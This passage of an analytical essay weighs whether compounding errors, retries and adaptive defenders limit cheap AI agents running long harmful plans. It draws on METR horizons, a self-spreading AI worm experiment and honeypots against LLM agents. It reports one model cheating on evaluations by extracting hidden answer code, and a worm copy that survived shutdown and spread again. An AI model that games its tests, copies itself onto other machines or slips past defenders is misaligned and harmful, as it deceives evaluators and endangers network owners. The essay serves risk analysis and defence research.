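A falling hazard rate is also hard to read as evidence of recovery because of how METR measures success. METR does not record when an agent fails during a task. It compares success on short tasks with success on long ones, and the tasks differ in more than length. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task but lower in some tasks than in others. The average curve will still have a k below 1, because low-hazard tasks account for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and it is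 consistent with METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

So the curve for METR's tasks as a group may not fit any one plan. The 6 percent estimate is far too high if the plan resembles tasks on which the agent always fails, while the skeptic's multiplication hardly matters if it resembles tasks on which the agent always succeeds. The reanalysis removes the grounds for confidence in an exponential decline, which put any sufficiently long plan out of reach, but success still falls with length on every curve in the table.

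In Hamilton's results, k has changed little as models have improved, while the hazard rate has fallen at all points of a task. The success curve therefore stretches over longer tasks but keeps nearly the same shape. On the k = 0.6 curve, an agent with a 6 percent chance at some task would need a horizon ten times as long, or a little over three doublings, to have an even chance.

### How an agent's own mistakes affect it

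METR's results come from varied tasks and can't show what goes wrong inside a run. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tested almost nothing but execution. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

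The models came from two open-weight families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so all but the largest count as low-compute models. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95 percent per turn would give the same result, so its accuracy must have dropped well below its near-perfect start. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, but a short test would have missed this difference because size gave almost no advantage on the first turn.

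To find out why accuracy dropped, Sinha and colleagues rewrote each model's record of earlier turns to include a chosen proportion of wrong answers. Even with a perfect record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone does some harm. This drop was smaller in larger models and almost absent in those with more than 200 billion parameters. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the proportion of wrong answers rose, and greater model size did not help. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and their explanation is that the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

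The hazard rises as the task goes on here, which looks like the opposite of Hamilton's finding, but both results can be right. The running total gives a model no sign that it has made a mistake, whereas an agent on a software task sees its program crash. METR's average also mixes easy and difficult tasks, which could hide a rising hazard in some of them.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering showed no sign of self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting old turns from the record also reduced it, while telling a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem. The developer of a cheap agent can use a small reasoning model and a harness that clears old text, but the agent will then use more tokens per step and lose some information.

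Reasoning also made a large difference in a second test, where the models had to add many numbers in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

A good harness would use a calculator to add up the numbers. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial, that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, and that their scoring gives no credit for corrected mistakes. However, they also found self-conditioning on more realistic benchmarks, including one where agents shop on a website.

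*ReflectPO* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to recover from errors, first measured how often an 8-billion-parameter model recovered without that training on two benchmarks of tool use over many turns. The model made at least one clear error in 79 percent of runs on one benchmark and 96 percent on the other. It later recovered from about 19 percent of its wrong steps, and it corrected everything in about 14 percent of the runs that contained errors. A larger model identified the errors, so the exact figures depend on how accurately it did so. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps at 99 percent accuracy, repairing 19 percent of mistakes raises the chance of success only from 0.004 to 0.03 percent, whereas repairing 90 percent would raise it to 37 percent.

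Whether an agent recovers from an error seems to depend heavily on whether it gets a signal that it has failed. *ASIWorld* (2026) put agents in a simulated world where they had to survive. Most of them eventually got past errors that the simulation reported, though often after much trial and error. They did worse when no error message prompted them, neglecting preparations or leaving out the last steps of a procedure whose instructions they had read much earlier.

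*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how silent errors spread. An agent working with a database leaves out a filter or picks the wrong column, saves the result, and uses it in every later step as if it were correct. The final answer can be internally consistent and still be wrong, and by then the original mistake is hard to find. A cheap heuristic agent is particularly exposed to this because it relies on error messages, and these mistakes don't produce any.

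Stronger models don't always correct a larger share of their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5, the weakest of three models, corrected 26.8 percent of its errors without outside help, while the strongest corrected 16.7 percent. But GPT-3.5 initially got 34 answers in 100 wrong, and the strongest model only 6. If neither changed any correct answers to wrong ones, they ended with about 25 and 5 errors. The strongest model's errors may have been harder to spot. The survey reports better results when models use an outside check to correct their errors.

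Some mistakes persist however many times a model repeats a step. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles made of easy steps, found that once a model was consistently wrong about a single step, finishing became statistically impossible, even when the researchers took a majority vote over several answers. A model could be highly competent at every other step and still fail, because one bad step in a thousand is enough. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will finish this kind of task.

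### What METR's time horizons cover

The time horizons of frontier models have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had its 59-minute horizon in early 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026. She does not take the twelve-hour figure literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's horizon at about four hours for 80 percent success.

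Cheating has made the measurements harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. The exploits worked on a test environment and are little evidence of the model's ability to do long tasks, though one can reasonably argue that an agent willing to exploit flaws in its surroundings is more worrying than its score without cheating suggests.

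The choice of a 50 percent success rate also affects what the trend means. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, argues that horizons at a fixed success rate probably understate progress towards human level, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. A model can therefore match people on very long tasks while succeeding much less than half the time. An attacker who can tolerate many failures also has no reason to care about the 50 percent threshold.

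METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for any modern model with under 30 billion parameters. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports a two-second horizon for GPT-2, a 2019 model well below that size, but this does not show what small models can do in 2026. The open-weight models METR has tested recently are mostly far bigger. *How far behind are open models* cites METR's November 2025 result for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, which had a horizon of 58 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 15 minutes at 80 percent.

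General benchmarks suggest that the best low-compute models are respectable but clearly behind the frontier. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best open-weight model under 32 billion parameters a score of 42 on its index of many tests, against 57 for the frontier. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at 59.3 percent, ahead of an earlier Qwen model almost fifteen times its size. Neither result can be converted into a time horizon. Sinha and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think that short tests overstate how well small models would do on long tasks, because models that were equally good at one step differed greatly in how long they could keep going.

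Suppose, perhaps generously, that a low-compute model in a good harness has a horizon of one hour. A plan that would take a skilled human 100 hours is a hundred times that long, and the table puts the model's chance of completing it between 0.002 percent and 2 percent, depending on which of two equally good curves one extends. Most people would be reassured by the lower figure but not the higher one, especially if many copies could try.

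Both figures also hold only if the plan resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score. METR says most jobs are much messier, and that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The best frontier model scored 12 percent on Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026), a benchmark of difficult work in fields such as chip design, biology and law.

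Naam compared the task lengths that benchmarks suggest AI models can handle with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. From the company figures, he estimates that models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80 percent success. The benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since an expert may finish in one hour a task that takes METR's testers, who are less familiar with the work, up to ten hours. At least a threefold difference remains unexplained.

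*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 20 update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This matters for cheap agents because they have little to guide their trial and error when a plan has no clear score for each step.

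The tasks in METR's original suite also had plentiful resources and involved no interaction with other agents, so there was no defender to notice a failed attempt and change a password. When a defender is present, the hazard rate might well rise as the task goes on, because each action gives the defender another chance to see what is happening. A value of k estimated from unopposed tasks cannot rule this out.

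A plan can take a long time without being a long task in METR's sense. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because none of them depends on the others. Likewise, if a program tries the same short action on thousands of machines, its errors don't compound from one machine to the next, and pⁿ applies only to the steps it must get right on each machine.

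## Whether repeated attempts cancel the errors

An agent that rarely finishes a long task can start again. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of m runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If each run succeeds with probability p, an even chance of at least one success takes about 0.7 / p runs, and a 95 percent chance takes about 3 / p. The previous section put a low-compute model's chance of completing a 100-hour plan between 0.002 and 2 percent. At 2 percent, an even chance takes about 35 runs, which one person with a graphics card could manage. At 0.002 percent, it takes about 35,000 runs, which would probably require many machines.

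The main reply to the argument from compounding errors is that an agent can make repeated attempts, and this reply is much stronger if the agent doesn't have to start over after each mistake.

### Restarting and keeping progress

Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 44 percent of the time. If any failure sends it back to the start, a run succeeds with probability 0.44¹⁰, or 0.027 percent, and the agent needs about 3,700 runs on average. Most of those runs end at the first or second step, so the agent makes about 6,600 attempts at individual steps in total. If the agent keeps each success and repeats only the step that failed, it needs about 2.3 attempts per step and 23 for the whole task.

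For n steps, the average effort is

- restarting from zero: 1 / pⁿ runs
- keeping each success: n / p step attempts

With 100 steps instead of ten, an agent that keeps its progress needs about 227 attempts, while one that restarts needs a 36-digit number of runs. Even a single save, halfway through the ten-step example, reduces the number of runs needed from 3,700 full ones to about 121 half-length ones.

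In digital work, progress often survives a failed attempt. A file an agent has downloaded stays on the disk when the next command fails, and a harness can record what worked. Centrum.cz's Czech news report *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* describes Anthropic's October 2026 study of small models on cheap home devices. According to the report, a 9-billion-parameter model set itself up on a new device 45 percent of the time, and 61 to 84 percent when it had notes from earlier generations.

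The example assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Notes can raise that chance, as they did for Anthropic's model, but a long record of failures can lower it through the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured. A fresh copy given the useful findings without the failed attempts may get the benefit of the notes without much of the harm.

### When another attempt helps

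Repeated attempts can cancel errors only if each attempt is quick. A bicycle lock with four digits has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who tries one every three seconds can try them all in a little over eight hours. With eight digits, the same thief needs nine and a half years. Physical work is often slow. If a laboratory procedure takes three weeks and works 1 percent of the time, a single laboratory can try it about 17 times a year and has about a 16 percent chance of succeeding at least once in that time.

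The agent also has to recognise success when it occurs. It is easy to see whether a lock has opened, but many results look much the same whether they are right or wrong. Researchers who ask a model the same questions many times measure coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage on maths problems passed 95 percent as the number of answers grew, while three methods of choosing one answer, including a majority vote, stopped improving at around 100 answers. On some problems, 1 percent of the answers or fewer were correct, so a majority vote was unlikely to choose one. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar gap on hard geometry problems. Going from 8 answers to 16 raised coverage from 60 to 69 percent, but a trained selection method still chose a correct answer only about 38 percent of the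 time.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that this can happen however many samples a model produces. More samples make a useful action more likely to appear, but they don't show which action is useful. That takes another source of information, such as a check on each step, and a check on the finished result alone may not be enough. An agent can save its progress only if it can tell when a step has succeeded.

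An imperfect check limits what retries can achieve. Suppose the agent accepts every correct result it produces but also accepts a wrong one with probability q, and stops at the first result it accepts. From the formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), its chance of ending up with a correct result, however many attempts it makes, is at most

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p at 1 percent and q at 5 percent, the limit is about 17 percent. The first few attempts help almost as much as they would with a perfect check, and later ones help less and less.

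The same formula applies when a failed attempt does lasting damage. Retries work only if failures are reversible. Someone assembling a bookcase can remove a misplaced screw and try again, but a diamond cutter can't undo a bad split. If q is the chance that a failure ruins everything, the formula gives the chance that the agent succeeds before that happens. Harmless failures don't affect this chance because they only cause delay.

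For repeated attempts to work, failures must also not alert anyone. A bank card's four-digit code has as many combinations as the bicycle lock, but many cash machines keep the card after three wrong guesses. At those machines, a thief guessing at random has a 0.03 percent chance of getting in, whereas unlimited guesses would guarantee success by the end of the day. If the defender reacts only some of the time, q is the chance that a failed attempt brings a response that ends the whole effort.

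The table applies the formula to ten steps in a row, assuming the agent keeps its progress after each one. A failure is fatal if it does irreparable damage, provokes a decisive response, or goes unnoticed and spoils the result.

| Chance of success per attempt | 0.1% of failures are fatal | 1% are fatal | 10% are fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 99% | 88% | 30% |
| 10% | 91% | 42% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 39% | 0.1% | About 1 in 24 billion |

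If one failure in a hundred is fatal, an agent that succeeds on 44 percent of its attempts will still usually finish. An agent that succeeds on 1 percent will finish only about half the time, because it fails about 99 times for every success and each failure carries the same small risk. Retries are therefore least reliable for the agents that need them most, unless those agents' failures are almost completely harmless. This weakens the idea that persistence can make up for a lack of ability.

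The last condition is that the copies must not all make the same error. The walker in the first section who keeps a hand on a detached block of wall circles it forever, and so would a thousand walkers who started beside the same block and followed the same rule. METR's results for GPT-5 show a milder version of this problem. On tasks close to the model's time horizon, retries could have made a difference only for the third or so where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

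The geometry results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If all the problems had been equally difficult for the model, doubling the number of answers would have raised coverage from 60 to about 84 percent. It reached only 69, presumably because the problems that were still unsolved after eight answers were mostly ones the model rarely gets right. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) derives a formula for such mixtures of easy and hard problems. With K attempts per problem,

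coverage ≈ exp(−ζ × K^(−α))

where ζ and α are constants that depend on the model and the problems. If α is 0.5, for example, halving a small unsolved share takes four times as many attempts, and halving it again takes another four times as many. With equally difficult problems, the same fixed number of extra attempts would halve it each time.

Better training doesn't necessarily remove blind spots. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines models trained by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, and warns that success on one attempt can rise while success within 256 attempts falls. For example, a model that always solves the same half of a problem set scores 50 percent however often it tries, while a model with a 5 percent chance on every problem scores 5 percent on one attempt and nearly 100 percent within 256. Someone who plans to run thousands of copies might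 well prefer the second model, despite its lower score on one attempt.

### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading agent that failed in most of its individual attempts. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras and printers. In each machine they planted at least one publicly known type of weakness, either a documented software flaw or a common mistake such as a reused password.

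In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of the worm on one extra machine, told it nothing about the network's layout or weaknesses, and let it run for seven days without human help. Because the worm could change its own code, and possibly its own records, they also inspected the machines directly to confirm which ones it had taken over.

All the decisions came from one open-weight model, published in 2025, which the team did not train further. It ran on a single datacenter or workstation graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold a model of more than 100 billion parameters with heavy quantization. Guan and colleagues did not name the model, so it may have well over 30 billion parameters, the cutoff for low-compute models. The experiment is good evidence about agents that run on one processor, but weaker evidence about agents that run on a laptop.

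| Stage | Average number of machines per run, out of 33 | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 31.3 | 82% of attempts |
| Took full control | 23.1 | 44% of attempts |
| Copied itself and started the copy | 20.4 | 88% of machines taken |

The worm therefore took over 70 percent of the network and copied itself to 62 percent. The paper's figure of 73.8 percent for machines taken over seems to be a share of the machines whose weakness the worm had identified. The 44 percent success rate probably also leaves out attempts that never identified the weakness, because the results for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34 percent.

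With a 44 percent success rate and no retries, a worm would take 23 machines in a row about once in 160 million runs. The Toronto worm took an average of 23 machines per run because a failure didn't force it to start over. It kept each machine it took, its copies shared the information they gathered, and when one copy gave up on a machine, another could try later. It made about 66 attempts per run on average, and its longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

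One accident showed how durable this progress can be. The researchers had mistakenly included a file of administrators' passwords with the worm's code, and the copies found it and spread very quickly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped all the copies except one they had missed, which still had the passwords, shared them again and set off a second wave. The researchers left this run out of the main results.

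Retries worked much less well on some machines than on others. The worm took the easiest machine in all 15 attempts across the runs, but took two others only once each, in 49 and 54 attempts. If every attempt on every machine had had a 44 percent chance, results that poor would be practically impossible. At roughly 2 percent per attempt, the worm would have needed about 150 attempts on each of these two machines for a 95 percent chance of taking it, and it made three or four per week. The worm spread steadily at first, then slowed as mostly difficult machines remained.

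Some of the failures were irreversible. The researchers classified one type as cases where the agent did the right thing but the target was already unresponsive or damaged, probably because of an earlier attempt. Recognising success was easier, partly because the harness checked that the agent had met each phase's goal before letting it continue.

The attempts were cheap but slow. The 15 runs shared 30 processors for a week, which comes to at most about five processor-hours per attempt, or ten dollars at the rental price used in the first section. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each additional machine at zero, because the worm is meant to run on its victims' hardware. The worm still took about five days to reach half the network, far slower than older worms that carry fixed instructions, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Agents that need that many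 calls per attempt cannot make thousands of attempts overnight on one graphics card, as the agents in the earlier example could with very short attempts.

### Information or judgement

Earlier evaluations had mostly found that small models were too weak to be a serious cyber threat. Guan and colleagues think those evaluations confused two kinds of weakness. A model can lack information, such as the exact form of a command or a fact about the system it is working on, or it can lack the judgement to decide what to do next. Small models store fewer facts in their parameters, and the researchers hypothesize that this explains most of the models' poor performance. If so, a harness can compensate by supplying the right fact when the model needs it, much as an open-book exam helps a student who reasons well but has a poor memory.

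The harness in the experiment recorded what the agent found on the network, so that a discovery remained available long after the original output had dropped out of the model's limited memory. It also selected guidance from a library and a database that people had compiled in advance, which gave the agent information that its surroundings would not have provided.

The best support comes from three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The model could not have memorised these flaws, but the harness supplied public documents when needed. The worm took these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 percent, compared with 32 percent on the other 30 machines. The comparison isn't a fair test, because the new flaws may have been easier to exploit and the document for two of the machines already contained instructions. But it does show that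 a small model can exploit a flaw it didn't learn about in training when the information is public.

The failures only partly fit the hypothesis. In 66 percent of the failures after the worm had identified the weakness, it chose a suitable approach but made a mistake in carrying it out, often in the code. The researchers conclude that precision was a bigger obstacle than strategy. Precision is neither information nor judgement, although examples of correct code might improve it. When the worm failed to identify a weakness, it had often hallucinated flaws or concentrated on a familiar service and ignored the vulnerable one. Those look like errors of judgement. The percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the reasons for failure.

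The researchers also built some of their own judgement about when to persist and when to stop into the harness. During development they had noticed that the model stuck with hopeless approaches, so they made the harness force it to drop an approach after repeated failures. The harness also decided which tools the model could use at each stage, limited the number of steps and used a separate call to the model to check each plan against what had already failed. Guan and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the model failed quickly when it had a single set of instructions and free access to the tools.

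A better test would give a small model and a frontier model the same harness and documents. If the gap between them nearly closed, lack of information would probably explain it. The worm experiment used only one model, so it cannot settle this. But the source of the judgement may not matter much to the skeptical argument. Once someone has written a good harness, anyone who gets hold of it can use it with a cheap model, even when the people who wrote it aren't there. The skeptic can still reply that someone has to write a harness for each new kind of task.

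### What the experiment leaves open

The network was about as favourable to the worm as possible. Every machine was vulnerable, whereas real networks mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. Every machine could also reach every other, and Guan and colleagues say that even basic division of the network into separate parts would have limited the spread substantially. The network had no antivirus software or other active defence, and nobody was monitoring it.

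The last of these affects the retry argument most, since the worm could fail hundreds of times without consequences. It didn't try to hide, because the researchers had deliberately given it no means of doing so. Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University, in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, called the experiment "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He thought that even basic monitoring could have flagged some of the worm's activity. Suppose each failed attempt had even a 10 percent chance of leading to a response that stopped the whole worm. With a 44 percent success rate per attempt, the formula above then gives the worm about a 6 percent chance of taking 23 machines. That estimate is probably too low, because real defenders don't usually stop everything at once, but it shows how much the result depends on failed attempts drawing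 no response.

People also did some of the hardest engineering. The model often made mistakes when it tried to install copies of the worm by itself, so the researchers wrote tools to do this. The 88 percent success rate for copying was measured with those tools, although the model still had to handle problems they didn't cover. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, pointed out in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that a human still has to launch such an agent.

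The main runs did not test whether the worm could run on stolen computing power, because all the copies used the shared pool of processors outside the simulated network. Their requests passed back through the chain of parent copies to the first machine. Switching off that machine would apparently have cut every copy off from the model, even though the paper describes a worm with no single point of failure.

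The researchers tested the missing part separately on the five machines they had designated as having graphics processors. Starting with full control of the machine, the worm installed the model, got it running and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent). It succeeded in 30 of the 32 when the new copy could rely on the existing pool. Since the worm can retry, a 69 percent success rate is probably enough to establish it on some machines with suitable hardware. But the Toronto experiments did not show the complete process, from break-in to independent operation to further spread, in one continuous run. Centrum.cz reports that one model in Anthropic's study did complete such a cycle, though only on emulated devices that accepted connections without a password or other check.

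GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the main bottleneck for highly damaging worms as the development of "elite exploits", which work against widely used software without any action by the user. The Toronto worm used weaknesses that were already public, so its results provide little evidence about whether a small model could develop an elite exploit by trying many times.

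The paper came out as a preprint in June 2026, while under peer review. No reviewed version or independent replication appears to have followed by October. Replication will be difficult because the team has withheld the code, the name of the model and parts of the method, and plans to give access only to researchers the university has vetted. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that for now the figures rest on one team's work. Published critics mostly question how far the results apply to defended networks, and they do not dispute that the worm spread on the network in the study.

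### Steps that allow only one attempt

The experiment shows that a low success rate per attempt does not rule out a long chain of successes. In the formula pⁿ, n should therefore count only the steps at which a failure ends the plan or goes unnoticed. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with a 44 percent chance of success, and the agent can safely repeat 97 of them. It gets through those 97 in about 220 attempts. If it has only one chance at each of the other three, the whole plan succeeds 8.5 percent of the time, compared with one time in a 36-digit number if every failure forces a restart.

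The compounding argument is still strong for plans with many steps that the agent cannot retry or whose failure it cannot detect. An agent that tries to deceive a particular official may not get a second conversation once the official is suspicious. An agent that uses up its only supply of some material, or locks itself out of the only account that gives it access, cannot try again. Undetected failures are just as bad. If a laboratory product has a flaw that shows only when someone uses it, every later step appears to succeed, and the plan fails anyway.

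Silent errors can still compound even when retries seem to prevent it. Consider an agent that succeeds in 44 percent of its attempts at each step and keeps its progress when it retries. If its check passes 5 percent of failed attempts, the agent gets all steps right 54 percent of the time in a ten-step plan, but only 0.2 percent of the time in a 100-step plan. If the check passes only 0.1 percent of failed attempts, the agent gets all 100 steps right 88 percent of the time. For long plans, the quality of the checks can therefore matter more than the ability of the model.

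Plans differ greatly in how many one-shot steps they contain. Software that repeats the same short action across thousands of neglected machines has few of them, so compounding errors give little reason to be confident that it will stay below the legal threshold. Defenders may provide a better reason. A plan to kill ten million people would probably involve physical work, slow feedback and particular people or institutions that the agent had to get past, all of which make retries harder. But nobody seems to have counted the one-shot steps in such plans.

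A step that one agent can attempt only once may still get many attempts if many people run the same software. If 30 separate groups each have an 8.5 percent chance of success, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one succeeds. This assumes that the groups don't all fail at the same point for the same reason, and that defenders learn nothing from the early failures.

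## Brittleness against defenders who adapt

Repeated attempts work best when nobody reacts to the failures. The second premise of the skeptical argument is that defenders will react, and that cheap heuristic agents will cope badly because they are brittle.

An agent is brittle if it performs well in familiar conditions and its performance collapses when an opponent picks the conditions. Let S(e) be the agent's chance of success in conditions e. Then

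- usual performance = the average of S(e) over the conditions the agent normally meets
- worst-case performance = the lowest S(e) over the conditions an opponent can bring about

A brittle agent usually performs well but performs badly in the worst case, while a weak agent performs badly even in the usual case. Suppose a weak agent breaks into 20 percent of networks of every kind, while a brittle one breaks into 90 percent of ordinary networks but only 1 percent of those with a certain trap. In ten independent attempts on networks with the trap, the weak agent has an 89 percent chance of at least one success and the brittle agent about 10 percent. An ordinary benchmark would still rank the brittle agent far higher, because it measures only usual performance.

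Obstacles also differ in whether they respond to the agent. A fixed obstacle, such as a strong password, stays the same whatever the agent tries, so the agent's notes about it stay true and become more useful over time. An adaptive defender watches the agent and changes the defences. After seeing a few attempts, the defender can block the methods the agent has not yet tried. The agent's notes also go out of date, and the defender can plant false information for it to record. The copies of the Toronto worm shared what they found, so in a defended network one false finding might have misled many of them.

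### Why one countermeasure might stop every copy

The argument for brittleness builds on Gigerenzer's idea of ecological rationality, which holds that a heuristic works because it fits its surroundings. The owner of a network controls much of what an intruding agent encounters, and can therefore look for the feature the heuristic depends on and change it. If people were walking through a maze by keeping one hand on the wall, anyone who knew this could trap all of them by moving a section of wall.

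Large numbers of copies help an attacker much less when one countermeasure can defeat them all. If a thousand copies each have an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.004 percent. But if a defender has a 90 percent chance of finding a countermeasure that defeats every copy, the chance that all of them fail is at least 90 percent, however many copies there are.

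But the argument depends on three conditions. Somebody has to be watching, or at least have prepared for this kind of agent. The change has to leave the network usable, since a hospital can't protect its patient records from intruders by switching off the server for good. And the agent has to keep using the rule that no longer works. A language model can read a result and try something else, so copies of one model don't follow a single fixed rule as the walkers do. They may still share habits that a defender can exploit, which experiments could test.

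### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best-known example of exploitable skill comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They weren't good at Go, but they steered KataGo into blunders, most famously by letting it build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect in time. The attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it well enough to win without a computer's help.

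Repairing the weakness was difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training on hand-made positions that showed the problem, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the repaired programs withstood known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every repaired program, mostly with new versions of the ring.

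The persistence of this weakness gives the skeptical case some support. If developers can't train a blind spot out of a superhuman program, AI attackers probably have blind spots too, and a countermeasure might keep working even after attackers learn of it. But the stronger player was the brittle one here, so brittleness isn't limited to heuristic agents, and a defence that relies on AI may also have blind spots that attackers can find.

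The Go attackers could also practise as much as they liked against an unchanging copy of KataGo. A defender can download an open-weight model and do the same, but can't practise against a harness that the attacker keeps private. A 97% failure rate also makes a Go program hopeless, while an attacking agent with the same rate may still do a lot of harm on the three networks in 100 where it succeeds.

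### Decoys and traps against AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate use, so anyone who accesses it is probably an intruder. Defenders have long used honeypots against people, and these decoys may work even better against language models, because the models act on whatever text a system returns to them.

*Perry* (2025) describes tests of several decoy designs against an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had to steal data from a network. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used web applications with known flaws, defended by an AI model that read each application's source code beforehand and planned decoys to suit it. Once an attacker revealed itself, for example by touching a decoy, all its later requests went to an isolated copy of the application. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested two low-compute models on a mock record-keeping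 service with one planted weakness.

| Experiment | Attacking model | Real successes without the defence | Real successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Perry* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 with each of three decoy designs |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 tasks | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the ARTEX attack framework | 20 of 40 tasks | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
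| Roh and colleagues, new tasks | The same | 15 of 20 tasks | 0 of 20 |
| Ghifiardi | 9.7 billion parameters | 0 of 1 run | 2 of 2 runs, with decoys only |
| Ghifiardi | 4 billion parameters | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20, with the weakness closed |

In *Perry*, the agent spent about 90 percent of its commands on decoys. This is better evidence of brittleness than the fall from two successes in ten to none, which could easily be chance.

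Roh and colleagues report much stronger results. ARTEX still carried out successful attacks on 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, but all of them hit the isolated copy. The defence usually identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in under half a minute. It could therefore work even against a competent attacker, as long as the attacker did something suspicious before finding the real weakness. Planning the decoys cost a little over two dollars per application.

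The test setup favoured the defence by sending all the attacker's requests through a single channel, so the defence always knew which ones belonged together. A real attacker could change its identity and start afresh. The researchers also ran each task only once per condition and didn't test whether simply blocking the same clients would have worked as well.

Ghifiardi's results are less encouraging about decoys. In both runs with decoys, the 9.7-billion-parameter agent ignored every decoy, found the real weakness and exported the protected records. In the single run without decoys, it also found the weakness but ran out of time. So few runs show only that an agent can ignore a decoy when an easier way in is available.

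Ghifiardi separated the effect of decoys from that of ordinary security for the 4-billion-parameter agent. Closing the planted weakness, a fixed obstacle, alone cut successful exports from 20 in 20 to none. Adding a decoy password prevented nothing further, but it let the system identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of 20 runs.

Roh and colleagues' frontier attacker got through the decoys more often than ARTEX did, and it never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs against them. ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports it also called another item a decoy, so recognising one trap didn't always prevent it from missing another. Weaker models may well be easier to fool, but these two attackers also had different harnesses and instructions, and no experiment here varied model size alone.

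### What the UK's simulated networks measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published some of the most widely cited results on AI attacks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Completing it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

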